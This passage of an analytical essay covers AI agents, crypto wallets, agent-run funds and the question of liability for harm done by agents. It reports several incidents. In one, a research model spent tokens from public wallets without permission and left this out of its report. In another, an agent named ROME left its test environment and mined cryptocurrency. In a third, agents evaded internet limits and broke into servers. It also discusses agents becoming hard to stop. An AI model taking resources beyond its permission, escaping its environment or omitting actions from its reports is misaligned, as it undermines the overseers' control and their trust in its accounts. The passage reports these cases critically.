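Juels also co-edited a later survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), which is more cautious about what a wallet does. It distinguishes an agent's ability to make its own decisions from its ability to resist being shut down. A wallet gives an agent neither ability; it lets the agent make payments without asking a person each time, but the agent's operators can still turn off the computers it runs on.

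AI agents can also trade without crypto. In July 2026 the brokerage Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 accounts that let agents place orders, holding more than $100 million. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cautions that this is the company's count of opened accounts, which doesn't show how many are active or safe. The paper also distinguishes agents that can only read an account from agents that can place orders, which can lose money immediately even if their forecasts are no worse.

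*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources as a qualitatively new class of AI. The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own computing. If it could, it might no longer need an owner to keep it running. It would still need to rent a computer from a company, which could end the rental if it discovered what the agent was doing. Allen and colleagues agree that combining agents with decentralised systems, which no single company controls, could make them very hard to stop. The two papers may therefore disagree mainly about whether a wallet alone brings that outcome much closer.

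### What agents have done with crypto

Two cases resemble parts of what Marino and Juels describe, although neither involved a pyramid scheme or a hired criminal. In one, on June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and run it on a test version of Ethereum. The model needed tokens to pay the network's fees, but OpenAI hadn't given it any or allowed it to spend someone else's. After failing to get free test tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found one with enough tokens and used them.

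Grigera Naón reports that the model's reasoning addressed whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. The model then left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit on September 25.

The financial loss was close to zero, but the model's reasoning is more worrying because it relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's permission. A similar mistake with real money could be expensive and hard to reverse. However, OpenAI could still control the model, and it later added protections against going online in similar tests. The case is good evidence that an agent may take funds without permission, but weak evidence that crypto makes agents unstoppable.

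In the other case, Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an experimental agent called ROME left its testing environment and used computing power meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told ROME to do this. Mining earns new tokens by doing the computing work that keeps a blockchain running. This case comes closer to the fear of agents that acquire their own resources, because mining turns computing power directly into something an agent could spend.

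AI agents can also do damage that doesn't involve cryptocurrency. Grigera Naón describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got past the limits on their internet access during an internal security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Much larger losses have come from people buying tokens linked to AI agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied projects that claim to use AI to invest in crypto. Two of the researchers work with Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. Only three of ten prominent projects actively traded with pooled money. Even for projects with public wallets, the researchers couldn't confirm whether software or a person had approved the trades.

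They also examined 11 funds that agents supposedly ran and the 925,323 people who held the related tokens. The funds had paper gains of more than $30 million, while the token holders lost a combined $191.7 million, an average of about $207 each. But the top 1% of wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion, and given the combined loss, the losers must have lost about $2.4 billion.

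These losses look more like ordinary crypto buyers' memecoin losses than like damage done by a rogue agent. In many cases AI may have been mainly part of the sales pitch. Developers of one leading agent framework told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Some of the agents may still have traded on their own, but no one can tell from the public ledger which ones did, because it records transfers out of a wallet but not who or what decided to make them.

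Marino and Juels expected this difficulty. If an agent runs a scam and nobody realises that it isn't a person, a tracing company can include the stolen money in its crypto total while counts of AI harms leave it out. The AI record would then understate the harm agents do.

It is also unclear who would have to compensate the victims. Grennan (2026), in *FinTech Regulation in the United States*, finds that legal frameworks hardly exist for AI systems that make their own crypto transactions. She considers treating such a system somewhat like a corporation, with its own rights and duties, somewhat like an animal, or as a product whose developer is liable for defects. She expects the eventual rules to combine these approaches.

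Product liability seems the most useful of the three to a victim. The comparison with animals mainly concerns protecting the agent from exploitation. Treating the agent as a corporation would let the victim sue it, but an agent with $20,000 in its wallet can't repay a person who has lost $300,000. A developer might be able to, if the victim can identify the developer.
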